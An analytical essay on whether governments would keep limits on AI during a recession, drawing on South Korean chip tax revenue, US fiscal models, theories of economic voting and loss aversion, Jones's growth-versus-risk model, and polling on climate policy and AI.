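South Korea taxes the profits from the memory chips that American data centres import. Its national tax revenue rose by 37.4 trillion won (about $24 billion) in 2025, to 373.9 trillion, according to government figures in Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductors and the U.S. Stock Market Drive 37 Trillion Won More*. Corporate tax supplied 22 trillion won of the increase, and income tax, helped by the boom in American shares, supplied 13 trillion. Not all of the increase came from AI, since phones and ordinary computers need memory chips too.

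Revenue kept rising in 2026. In the first four months it was 21.9 trillion won, or 15.4%, higher than a year earlier, Herald Business reported. Revenue in June was 5.5 trillion won higher than in June 2025, according to finance ministry data in Asia Business Daily (2026). Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two main chipmakers, paid more than 11 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of the year. Their annual total could exceed 100 trillion won, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix pay 11 trillion won in corporate taxes* (2026). That would be more than a quarter of all national tax revenue in 2025.

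In March, while South Korea's government was considering extra spending to offset the effects of the war in the Middle East, the finance minister told parliament that strong tax revenue from chips and share trading made this possible without issuing more bonds, according to Bloomberg's *S.Korea Sees Strong Tax Revenue, Eyes Extra Budget Without Bonds* (2026). Parliament passed an extra budget in April. South Korea was using revenue from AI to protect itself against an unrelated shock, so an American limit on AI during an oil crisis would reduce that revenue when the government needed it most. Companies pay much of their tax on the previous year's profits, which would give the government some time to adjust.

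### Whether AI could repair federal finances

Some people hope that AI will improve U.S. public finances as it has South Korea's. Elon Musk said in 2025 that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (Pringle 2026, *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*). The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. A government that counted on growth from AI to reduce its debt burden would have another reason to resist AI limits, even if AI had added little to its revenue so far.

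Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, tested this hope by modelling the economy and the federal budget over ten years. They assumed a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity and ran four scenarios: a broad rise like those in earlier technology booms, one that adds disruption to the labour market, one focused on health, and one that combines all three. In the broad boom, the annual deficit falls from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036, an improvement of about $2.2 trillion a year.

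AI could also create costs that earlier booms did not. People might live longer and draw more in pensions and health benefits. In a highly disruptive scenario, 3 million more people would be of retirement age by 2036. About 6 million fewer people might be in the labour force. Income might move from wages to profits, which the government taxes less heavily. Interest on the debt could cost around $60 billion more, Bove reported, and an AI arms race could add over $350 billion to defence spending over the decade. Together these costs would cancel half to two-thirds of the improvement, leaving the deficit at roughly 4% to 5% of GDP.

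The lost improvement is at least $1.1 trillion, of which interest and defence account for perhaps $100 billion a year. Most of it must therefore come from longer lives, lost jobs and the shift from wages to profits. An AI limit that slowed the replacement of workers could protect some tax revenue even as it delayed growth.

If the remaining improvement of about $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion a year built up evenly over the decade, a one-year delay would leave the 2036 deficit roughly $70 billion to $110 billion larger, more than ten times the $6 billion implied by CBO's assumption. Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable in their model, so the fiscal case against a limit depends mainly on which growth forecast a government believes.

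The Yale Budget Lab projects that an AI boom would bring limited benefits to the federal budget under current tax policy, as described in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Dynan and colleagues write in World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* that the gains depend on Congress restraining spending as the economy grows, and they consider such restraint unlikely. South Korea's extra budget and California's delayed health cuts suggest they are right.

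### Places that turn the money down

A local government that restricts data centres gives up some revenue. Suppose a county with Loudoun's tax rates refuses a data centre with a $1 billion building and $2 billion of servers, and the servers' taxable value averages 30% of their cost. The county gives up about $8 million a year on the building and $25 million on the servers. If it has 100,000 homes, that is about $330 per home each year. A county that would have offered the developer a large tax break gives up much less.

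Many places have accepted a loss of future tax revenue. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex land for a large data centre, and the developer pursued a revised plan outside the city limits. Such a refusal can cost a city revenue without reducing how much is built nationally. Voters who backed restrictions in the November 2026 ballot measures were also giving up future tax revenue, but not any existing service.

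Even Loudoun has become more selective. In March 2025, its supervisors ended automatic approval for data centres in areas zoned for them, so each new project now needs their consent. The county could afford this because it still collects tax from its existing data centres.

Virginia chose to tax data centres more. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* backed a state Senate proposal to end the industry's sales-tax exemption, even though data centres fund much of the county's budget. Legislators kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centres use, according to the Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly would owe about $9.6 million a year. The state expects the tax to raise up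 to $600 million a year.

The new tax makes data centres more expensive to run, but it also gives more parts of Virginia a reason to keep them. Most of the revenue will come from Loudoun and Prince William, but part of it will help close transit deficits in Arlington and Alexandria. If a limit on AI reduced data centres' electricity use, commuters there could face higher fares or fewer trains.

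## Why governments might give way, and why they might not

When a government limits AI, the country loses growth, stock market wealth and tax revenue, but those losses matter politically only if they threaten the people in office. Political scientists and economists have several theories of how that happens, but most predate the AI boom, so applying them to AI limits takes some guesswork.

### Voters and the election-year economy

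Economic voting means rewarding or punishing a government for recent economic conditions. A limit on AI could therefore lose a government votes even if nobody blamed the limit. Suppose a training pause slows the economy and unemployment rises. Voters who have never heard of the pause may vote against the president because they or their neighbours are out of work.

Growth in an election year affects American presidential elections far more than total growth over the term. *Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) found that voters don't intend this. People said they weighed all four years of a term about equally, but when they saw graphs of the economy under an unnamed president, their judgements depended mostly on the final year. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz, 2014) attributes this to the way governments and the media report the economy. Voters want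 to know total growth but mostly hear about recent changes, so they use those instead. When the researchers gave people the total, the bias disappeared.

The timing of a limit could matter as much as its size. In Furman's simulation, the end of the AI boom slows growth most in the first year. A president who imposed a similar limit soon after taking office, rather than at the start of an election year, would face voters after the worst of the slowdown had passed.

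Some researchers dispute the emphasis on the final year. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* (2016) argues that voters remember more than the final year. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied 595 elections in 70 countries and found that growth in the election year helped governments, but growth in the best year of the term helped them more. If so, a government that had already had a year of excellent growth could limit AI later at less political risk.

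Political polarisation may be a bigger problem for the theory. Ellis and Ura (2025), in *Partisan Polarization Mitigates Economic Voting in US Presidential Elections, 1952–2020*, report that the economy affects results less when the parties are further apart. *Is It Still the Economy?* (2025) uses county results to show that when polarisation is high, fewer voters punish the president's party for a weak economy, whether by switching sides or staying at home. But a few swing voters can still decide a close election.

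Voters also judge the economy by more than GDP growth. According to Brookings' *The economy weakened support for President Trump in 2025* (2026), high prices and economic pessimism drove a sharp fall in the president's approval. His party then lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, although the economy had grown at a 4.3% rate in the third quarter. This is weak evidence, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, but strong growth did not prevent the loss. A limit on data centres would slow growth but ease the prices of memory chips and electricity, and some voters might prefer that.

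### The investors' veto

In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that markets punish reform automatically, without anyone having to lobby or conspire. Businesses that expect a reform to reduce their profits invest less, workers lose their jobs, and officials back down. Political scientists call this kind of influence the structural power of business.

The sociologist Fred Block had made a similar argument in 1977, in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, an essay he later included in *Revising state theory* (1987). Officials of any ideology need a reasonably healthy economy, Block wrote, because it supplies their tax revenue and because the public turns against governments that preside over a slump. Private investors largely determine how healthy the economy is, so together they have a veto over policy, even though each is only trying to protect their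 own money. In his account of how a reforming government might fall, speculators sell the currency, the government responds with controls on prices and trade, and businesses stop investing. Unemployment then rises until the government gives up its programme or loses power.

This veto would work against an AI limit only if the lost investment were large enough to hurt and nothing replaced it. Both conditions are doubtful in the United States. About three-quarters of the extra spending on data centres goes on imports, and lower interest rates would revive some homebuilding. Block was describing a loss of confidence across the whole economy, whereas AI is one industry, though a very large one. His scenario would become more likely if investors in other industries took an AI limit as a sign that theirs would be next.

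Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein answered the theory in 1988 with a formal model. They showed that a government with the right taxes and transfers could divide income between workers and owners in almost any way without reducing investment. But investors who expected such a policy would cut back before it took effect. They studied redistribution rather than a ban, but their point about timing applies to both. If a legislature debated a construction moratorium for two years, lenders might withdraw long before it passed. If developers expected the law to exempt projects already under way, they would hurry to start building, and investment would rise before it fell.

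Block also thought that the veto fails in major wars, serious depressions and periods of postwar reconstruction. In a depression, investors have already stopped investing, so they have little left to withhold, and the public wants the government to act. The veto returns as the economy recovers.

### Losses hurt more than missed gains

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that most people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, most people preferred the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes against a reference point, usually what they already have, and that they feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, a tendency known as loss aversion.

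If voters think this way, a limit that only delays future income should be easier to keep than one that takes the same amount from people's pay. A construction ban that cut everyone's pay by $800 a year would probably cause far more anger than a delay in AI's productivity gains that cost them the same amount.

Political scientists have applied the same research to governments. Kurt Weyland used it to explain why Latin American presidents attempted drastic market reforms during severe economic crises, and why many voters supported them. In his account, people who were already losing heavily were willing to gamble. Barbara Vis studied welfare reform in Western Europe and argued that governments risk unpopular cuts when their economic or electoral position is getting worse.

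By this reasoning, a government in a recession should take more risks, but the theory doesn't predict which ones. Dropping a safety rule in the hope that AI will restore growth is a gamble, and so is a sweeping ban on automating jobs.

The theory's main weakness is that researchers can often choose the reference point after the fact. A worker whose retirement account doubled and then fell by a fifth might feel richer or poorer. Reference points also change over time. California used a windfall in tax revenue to delay health care cuts, and patients may now regard that coverage as theirs. The longer a boom lasts, the more of its gains people will treat as things they can lose.

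### Winners who don't know they would win

People may also fail to defend a future gain because they don't know that it would be theirs. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how this can defeat a policy that would benefit most voters. Here is their example with 100 voters and invented dollar amounts. A reform would give $200 each to 60 voters and take $200 each from the other 40. Forty of the winners already work in the industry that will benefit, so they vote for it. The remaining 60 voters know only that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose. Each of those 60 expects, on average:

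(20 × $200 − 40 × $200) ÷ 60 = −$67

They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 votes to 40. Loss aversion doesn't explain the result, because these voters weigh gains and losses equally. The status quo has an advantage because voters who approve a bad reform find out how it affects them and can repeal it, while voters who reject a good one don't find out how it would have affected them.

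Ciccone (2001) replied that uncertainty can also help a reform. If a few people will gain a lot and many will lose a little, those who end up losing may have voted for the reform because they hoped to gain. Once it passes, people move into the work that benefits from it and then defend it. Fernandez and Rodrik describe something similar in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where businesses opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its strongest defenders.

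Most people who would benefit from the next generation of AI models can't know it yet. A patient whose disease a future model would help cure has no reason to campaign against a training pause today. Once the model exists, its users know what they would lose without it, and some will have built careers on it. A government should therefore find it easier to keep a limit on models that nobody has used than to take away existing ones.

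But a limit also has unidentified winners, because nobody knows whose job or life it would save. On this argument, the uncertainty favours whatever is already in place. In late 2026 that is mostly the AI boom, but a country that had lived with a limit for several years might be slow to give it up.

### Credit for disasters that don't happen

Voters may give governments little credit for limiting AI to prevent a catastrophe, just as they have given little credit for preparing for natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, with roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. They gave it no detectable reward for preparation, even though each dollar spent on preparation prevented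 about $15 of future damage. For each dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparation before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election.

One explanation Healy and Malhotra suggest is that voters can see a relief cheque but can't see how bad the flood would have been without a levee. This problem would be severe for an AI limit, because most people have at least seen a flood on television, but nobody has seen the worst disasters that AI researchers fear. If a limit worked perfectly, its critics could say there had never been any danger.

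Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to disaster prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Survey answers are not votes, but the researchers also found that ballot measures to fund or require prevention passed as often as other measures. They think voters may not hear about prevention, partly because politicians underestimate its popularity and don't advertise it.

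If they are right, a president could earn credit for an AI limit by talking about it. But a serious limit would also face opposition from the industry, which could afford to tell voters what the limit cost. Levees rarely face such opposition, because few companies lose money when a town builds one.

### How much growth a safer future is worth

All these theories concern what people notice and how they react. The economist Charles Jones asks how much growth it would be reasonable to give up. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones considers an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Society should keep using it only until:

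v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here *g* is annual growth with AI, δ (delta) is the chance each year that the AI ends humanity, *c* is consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, so *v* is now about 6.

As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on a number called γ (gamma):

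v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1 ÷ (1 − γ), for γ above 1

The constant ū makes *v* equal 6 at today's consumption. If γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was, and the formula becomes *v*(c) = 7c − 1.

Suppose AI produces growth of 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Then *g* ÷ δ is 10, and society should stop when 7*c* − 1 = 10, or *c* = 1.57. It would use the AI for four and a half years, become 57% richer and run a total extinction risk of 4%. If the value of an extra dollar fell more slowly, halving each time consumption doubled, society would continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At an annual risk of 2%, it should not start in either case, because *g* ÷ δ would be 5 and *v* is already 6.

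A recession lowers consumption and therefore *v*, which makes growth slightly more valuable relative to safety. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, people at today's income, where *v* is 6, should accept an annual risk of up to 10% ÷ 6, or 1.67%. If a severe recession cut consumption by 5%, *v* would fall to 5.65 and the acceptable risk would rise to 1.77%. Even this small rise is overstated, because the formula assumes the lower income is permanent and recessions end.

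Someone who lost a third of their income would accept more risk, up to 2.7% a year. Jones makes the same point about poor people and poor countries. But this holds only if the person shares in the growth. A worker who expects to lose their job to AI and gain nothing from it has no reason to accept any of the risk.

Beliefs about AI matter much more than the recession. If a crash convinced people that AI would bring 5% growth instead of 10%, *g* ÷ δ would fall from 10 to 5. That is below 5.65, so society should stop at once, even with recession incomes.

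Health benefits could also change the answer. In a second version of the model, people face a single risk when they adopt AI. With γ at 2, they should accept a 4.9% risk in exchange for 10% growth, but a 29% risk if AI also halved the death rate. A politician defending AI in a recession might therefore do better to promise cures than higher pay.

Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and leaves out spending on safety, though he notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also favours a value of γ above 1, but cautions that such models use one number both for how people trade spending today against spending later and for humanity's willingness to risk extinction. The two could easily differ. Governments also do not decide like Jones's planner, who cares about everyone who will ever live, because an official with an election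 next year has a much shorter horizon.

### Three kinds of recession

Whether a recession would end AI limits probably depends on its cause. An outside-shock recession is caused by something unrelated to AI, such as an oil price spike. An AI-bust recession follows a collapse in AI investment or AI share prices. In a displacement recession, AI replaces workers faster than they find other jobs. The table gives a prediction for each type of recession and an observation that would refute it.

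| Recession | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | Governments suspend limits that hold back investment but keep cheap ones, such as incident reporting | Expensive limits survive as often as cheap ones |
| AI bust | Most limits survive the slump, and pressure to loosen them grows during the recovery | Governments repeal most limits while AI investment is still falling |
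| Displacement | Governments tighten limits on AI that replaces workers | Governments loosen those limits as job losses that voters blame on AI increase |

An actual recession may not fit one row. In late 2026, oil was above $100 a barrel and AI shares had just crashed, so both could contribute to a recession in 2027. For a fair test, researchers would need to classify the recession before looking at what governments did. If AI investment fell before other spending, it would count as a bust. If AI investment and output per worker kept rising while employment fell, displacement would be the more likely cause.

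In a recession caused by an outside shock, AI investment would be one of the few things still growing, so officials would have the most to fear from restricting it. Under Jones's model, they would have only slightly more reason to accept more risk. The pressure would come mainly from voters and investors, and economic voting implies that it would be greatest in an election year. Comparing countries in the same recession would help show whether dependence on AI was the reason governments dropped their limits. It would not be the reason if countries with hardly any AI investment dropped theirs as often as the United States or South Korea did.

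After an AI bust, a limit would do little to slow growth because companies would already have stopped building. Investors could not credibly threaten to stop investing when they had already stopped, and voters who had lost savings would be less likely to believe the industry's promises. Block's account suggests that the danger to limits would come when investment began to recover. Financial regulation went through a similar cycle after 2008.

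The prediction could fail because a bust also creates pressure for a rescue. Pension funds, insurers and towns with half-built data centres would ask for help, and a government already facing heavy losses might take risks to avoid more. Waiving safety rules would look attractive because, unlike a loan, it costs the Treasury nothing at first. But a rescue can also strengthen limits. For example, Congress could lend to a failing AI company on condition that it admit outside evaluators.

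**Displacement.** People who had lost their jobs to AI would know that it had left them worse off, so they wouldn't face the uncertainty in Fernandez and Rodrik's example. They might also abandon their usual party. *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era* (Schaffner and Soler, 2025) found, using surveys from 2020 to 2024, that partisans mostly stayed loyal unless they were suffering severe economic hardship. A displacement recession would cause such hardship for many more people.

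These voters would not necessarily want the limits that safety researchers want. A pause in training new models would not help an accountant whose employer had replaced her with an existing model. She would have more reason to support a rule against automating her job, or a tax on AI companies to fund an income for her.

A government might well prefer the tax, because it could help the unemployed without giving up growth. But as income moved from wages to profits, the government would rely more on AI companies for revenue. If it used that revenue to support millions of people who had lost their jobs, any later limit that reduced AI profits would threaten their incomes too.

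## What surveys show about growth, fear and limits

The United States has not had a recession since AI limits became a political issue, so no poll shows whether Americans would keep such limits during one. The closest well-studied precedent is concern about climate change during the Great Recession, which began in December 2007 and kept American unemployment high for years. Climate policy, like many AI limits, imposes costs now to prevent harm that is uncertain and mostly in the future.

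### Climate concern in the Great Recession

The share of Americans who believed in global warming fell from about 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010, according to NCEL's *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, a summary from a network of state legislators. Aton (2020), in *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, reports that nearly half of Americans in 2010 thought warnings about global warming were exaggerated, up 15 percentage points from 2007.

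The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen were among the first to link the fall to unemployment. When a state's unemployment rate rose, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", though the size of the effect varied with the state's politics. In national surveys, people in states where unemployment had risen were less likely to think global warming was happening and less likely to support policies against it. When unemployment rose in a California county, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue.

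The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal also blamed the recession, in a 2012 study of more than 30 years of American polls and some European ones. They argued that the weather, media coverage and party politics could not explain such a sudden change in opinion. They expected belief to recover once the job market did. Aton reports that the share of people who thought the warnings were exaggerated returned to its earlier level only in 2016, when unemployment was back to about 5%.

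Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz came to a different conclusion in 2017. They used a survey that questioned the same 1,043 Americans in late 2008 and again in 2011. They compared changes in each person's views with how badly that person said the recession had hurt them, and with local employment and house prices. None of these was closely related to whether people stopped believing in climate change or gave it a lower priority. But people were more likely to lose interest in climate policy if their member of Congress had voted against environmental laws.

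The earlier studies relied mainly on repeated cross-sections, in which pollsters question a new sample each time. If people in Florida become more sceptical of climate change as unemployment rises there, the job losses may have changed their minds, or a conservative movement may have grown in the state during the same months. A panel makes it easier to tell which explanation is right, because researchers can check whether the people who suffered most also changed their minds most.

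However, a panel study can miss an effect that reaches everybody. If a recession frightened the whole country, support for climate policy might fall from 60% to 50% among both people who had lost their jobs and people who had kept them. Researchers comparing the two groups would find no difference, even though the recession had caused the whole fall. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz's results are therefore good evidence that personal and local hardship had little effect on support, but weaker evidence that the recession as a whole had little effect.

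Their panel was also fairly small, and more than half of the 2008 respondents did not take part in 2011. A later analysis of a large election-survey panel did find that climate concern varied with economic conditions, but only among people in the labour force. Retired people and students hardly changed their views. That would make sense if people, including those who never lost a job, were responding to the risk of losing one.

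Mildenberger told Aton that voters had followed their party's leaders. In 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported action on climate change. A year later, many Republicans were calling climate science a hoax.

Even under this explanation, the recession may be partly to blame. High unemployment may have made it easier for Republican leaders to attack climate policy as too expensive, and their voters may then have followed them. Some members of Congress may also have been following their voters rather than leading them. If leaders matter this much, a recession would endanger AI limits mainly by giving politicians who already disliked the limits a better argument against them.

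### Gallup's question about the environment and growth

Since 1984, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans to choose between two statements. One puts environmental protection first, "even at the risk of curbing economic growth". The other puts growth first, even if the environment suffers to some extent. The question is useful here because people who choose protection have been told that it could slow growth.

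| Gallup survey | Share putting the environment first | Economy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | 70% | Dot-com boom |
| 2003 | 47% | Weak hiring after the 2001 recession |
| March 2009 | 42% | Great Recession |
| March 2010 | 38% | Unemployment near 10% |
| 2015 | 46% | Recovery |
| 2019 | 65% | Low unemployment |
| Early 2020 | 60% | Just before the pandemic recession |
| March 2021 | 50% | Unemployment just above 6% |
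| March 2026 | 58% | AI boom |

In March 2009, 51% of respondents put economic growth ahead of protecting the environment, the first majority for growth in the question's history, according to Gallup's *Americans*. A year later, growth led by 53% to 38%. Gallup's *Americans' Emphasis on Environmental Protection Shrinks* (2021) reports that growth led only when unemployment was above 7%, and that the environment won a majority only when unemployment was below 6%.

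The recession may not explain all of this. The falls in 2009 and 2021 both came soon after a Democratic president took office, and some people may have thought the environment needed less protection under that president. Gallup's *Americans Firm in Prioritizing Economy Over Environment* (2010) shows that the share of Americans who thought the environment was improving rose from 25% in 2007 to 41% in 2010. But support for putting the environment first also fell by 23 points between 2000 and 2003, mostly under a Republican president. The dot-com crash is a likely cause, although the terrorist attacks of September 2001 also gave Americans something else to worry about.

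An accident can temporarily outweigh a bad economy in public opinion. In April 2010, with unemployment still near 10%, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, causing a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. When Gallup repeated its question in May, support for the environment had risen sharply. A serious AI accident during a recession might similarly raise support for AI limits, at least for a while.

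Democrats' answers have changed more with unemployment than Republicans' have. In 2010, 49% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans put the environment ahead of economic growth. By 2021, when unemployment was lower, 71% of Democrats did, while Republicans were still at 22%. Gallup concluded that putting growth first had become the standard Republican position whether the economy was strong or weak. If views on AI followed the same pattern, a recession would reduce support for AI limits more among Democrats, who now favor them most.

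The environment has since regained its lead over economic growth, by 58% to 34% in Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*, from March 2026. Polls taken only in good economic years would have been a poor guide to what Americans wanted in 2010, and every recent poll on AI was taken in a year of growth.

### The pandemic downturn

Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so they worry less about an old threat when a new one appears. The pandemic was a good test because it brought both a deadly disease and a deep recession. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The average answer did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the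 threat to people's own families, the average fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

The same researchers found that the share of British tweets mentioning climate fell by more than half. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) also used British panel data and found that people gave climate a lower priority in 2020. People in Finland also gave the environment lower priority during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?* That study does not claim that economic trouble was the cause.

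These results are compatible if people still thought climate change was serious but paid less attention to it. Kahn told Aton something similar about the Great Recession, that recessions distract people from long-term problems but don't turn them into climate deniers. A government that dropped an AI limit in a recession might therefore go against majority opinion and still lose few votes.

The pandemic recession is a weak guide to a longer one, because governments replaced much of the income people lost and most jobs came back quickly. The type of policy probably matters too. *Economic insecurity, greenlash and the demand for climate policies in Europe* (2026) finds in data from 17 countries that greater economic insecurity is associated with lower support for climate policies that raise taxes on pollution. It suggests this is because these taxes raise prices when people are already worried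 about their future income.

Households don't pay directly for most AI limits, and a ban on new data centres could hold down electricity prices. Support for a ban might therefore survive a recession better than support for a carbon tax, except among data centre construction workers.

### What Americans say about slowing AI

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was about right. These figures come from a poll of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In May, 71% had answered "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026). Different pollsters asked the two questions, so the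 lower September figure doesn't mean people had become less worried.

The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, is that Americans want to slow AI development without halting it. That is closer to the pacing Dario Amodei has proposed than to a training pause.

Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. That 22-point gap is less than half the partisan gap on the environment in 2021. Most Republicans gave this answer while President Trump was opposing a slowdown. So far, they have not followed him on AI the way they followed their party's leaders on climate.

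Views on AI could still divide along party lines. In the same poll, only 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither party. Many people have probably not yet linked AI to their party loyalties, and experience with climate policy suggests that this can change within a year or two.

Support for particular rules is even higher. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults said companies should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, only 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI. The institute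 campaigns for AI safety rules, but its result is consistent with the other surveys.

Supporting these rules in a poll is easy because the questions, at least as the pollsters summarise them, include no drawbacks. Someone who wants the government to block risky systems may not have considered that their employer could be waiting for one of those systems.

### Questions that name a price

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules that make AI safe and protect people's data, even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that favours regulation, but the memo is reporting Gallup's results.

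In the same poll, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. So at least 59% wanted both safety rules that might slow AI and an American lead. They could get both if other countries slowed down too, but the answers don't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

A Fox News poll of registered voters came closer to forcing that choice. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that would manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But careful development sounds sensible to almost anyone, and respondents could choose it while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

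Opponents of regulation argue that premature rules would throw away economic gains and let China take the strategic lead, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). A tougher survey question would include the economic cost. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would accept a one-year delay if it left the country about $800 per person poorer each year, roughly the cost implied by the IMF's highest growth forecast. They could vary the amount at random between respondents to find where support drops below half. They could also ask whether people would accept a delay if it meant China would build the most powerful AI first.

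The argument about growth might persuade more people than the one about China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the September poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most said the same about growing the economy, and slightly fewer than half said it about competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important.

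Gallup's environmental trend allows a rough guess at how a recession would affect support for limiting AI. If support for AI safety rules fell by 23 points, as support for putting the environment first did between 2000 and 2003, it would drop from 80% to 57%. The same fall would reduce the share who think AI is developing too quickly from 64% to 41%. Safety rules would then keep their majority, but a deliberate slowdown might not have one. The 57% figure may be too high, because Gallup's AI question mentioned only slower development of AI, while its environmental question mentioned slower growth of the whole economy.

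### Fear of losing work to AI

Fear for jobs could strengthen or weaken support for AI limits. A May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) found that most Americans, young and old, expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Younger people were less likely to expect this, but they may be growing more pessimistic. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had become more negative after improving for two years. Young adults' attitudes changed the most, including their views of AI's effect on jobs.

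Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could imagine driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. Someone like him has a personal reason to want limits on AI.

People who are pessimistic about AI in general are more likely to want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 65% of all respondents. But pessimism about AI covers much more than jobs, so the figure can't show whether someone who lost work to AI would want it regulated.

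About 8 in 10 adults in the September poll also wanted the government to make protecting American workers a priority. An electrician who wires data centres and a truck driver who fears automation could both give that answer, though a ban on building data centres would threaten the electrician's job and do little to protect the driver's. Politicians could use the wish to protect workers to argue against a ban in a recession caused by an oil shock, but the same wish would be a reason to limit automation if AI itself were putting people out of work.

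### How much voters care

Most of these polls measure what people prefer, but politicians also need to know whether people care enough to vote on it. AI can seem like a high or a low priority depending on how pollsters ask. When they read out a list of issues and ask how important each one is, people rate AI as very important. Pollsters can also ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, which makes them choose one. When Gallup (2026) did this in June, 36% named an economic problem. The same voter could tell one pollster that human control of AI was extremely important and tell another that the worst problem was inflation.

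The ballot measures of November 2026 are firmer evidence than any poll, because people who voted to restrict data centres knew that their votes would count. But they were voting on a single issue while the economy was growing quickly. In a general election during a recession, they would choose between candidates who differed on jobs, prices and other issues, and many might vote for one who promised to lift the restrictions they had supported.

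## Climate policy after 2008: what was dropped and what held

The Great Recession hit many countries while their governments were writing their first serious climate laws. Some of those laws never passed, some lost the parts that cost money, and some are still in force. If the recession was why governments weakened or dropped climate policies, they should have done so mainly where a policy became more expensive in the slump, and countries that kept growing should have done so less.

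### The American bill that died in the Senate

On 26 June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, 219 to 212. It would have set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, a system called cap and trade. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on it because no version could get near the 60 votes needed to end debate.

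Opponents used the recession to argue against the climate bill. Weiss (2010), in *Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death*, quotes a refiners' group telling senators that the Senate's version would destroy millions of jobs. Weiss, who worked for a think tank that supported the bill, lists the recession as a cause of the bill's failure, alongside united Republican opposition and industry spending. He notes that since 1970 Congress had passed no major environmental law in a year when unemployment averaged more than 7.7%. But there were only three such years before 2009 (1975, 1982 and 1983), and in two of them the president was Ronald Reagan, who opposed new regulation.

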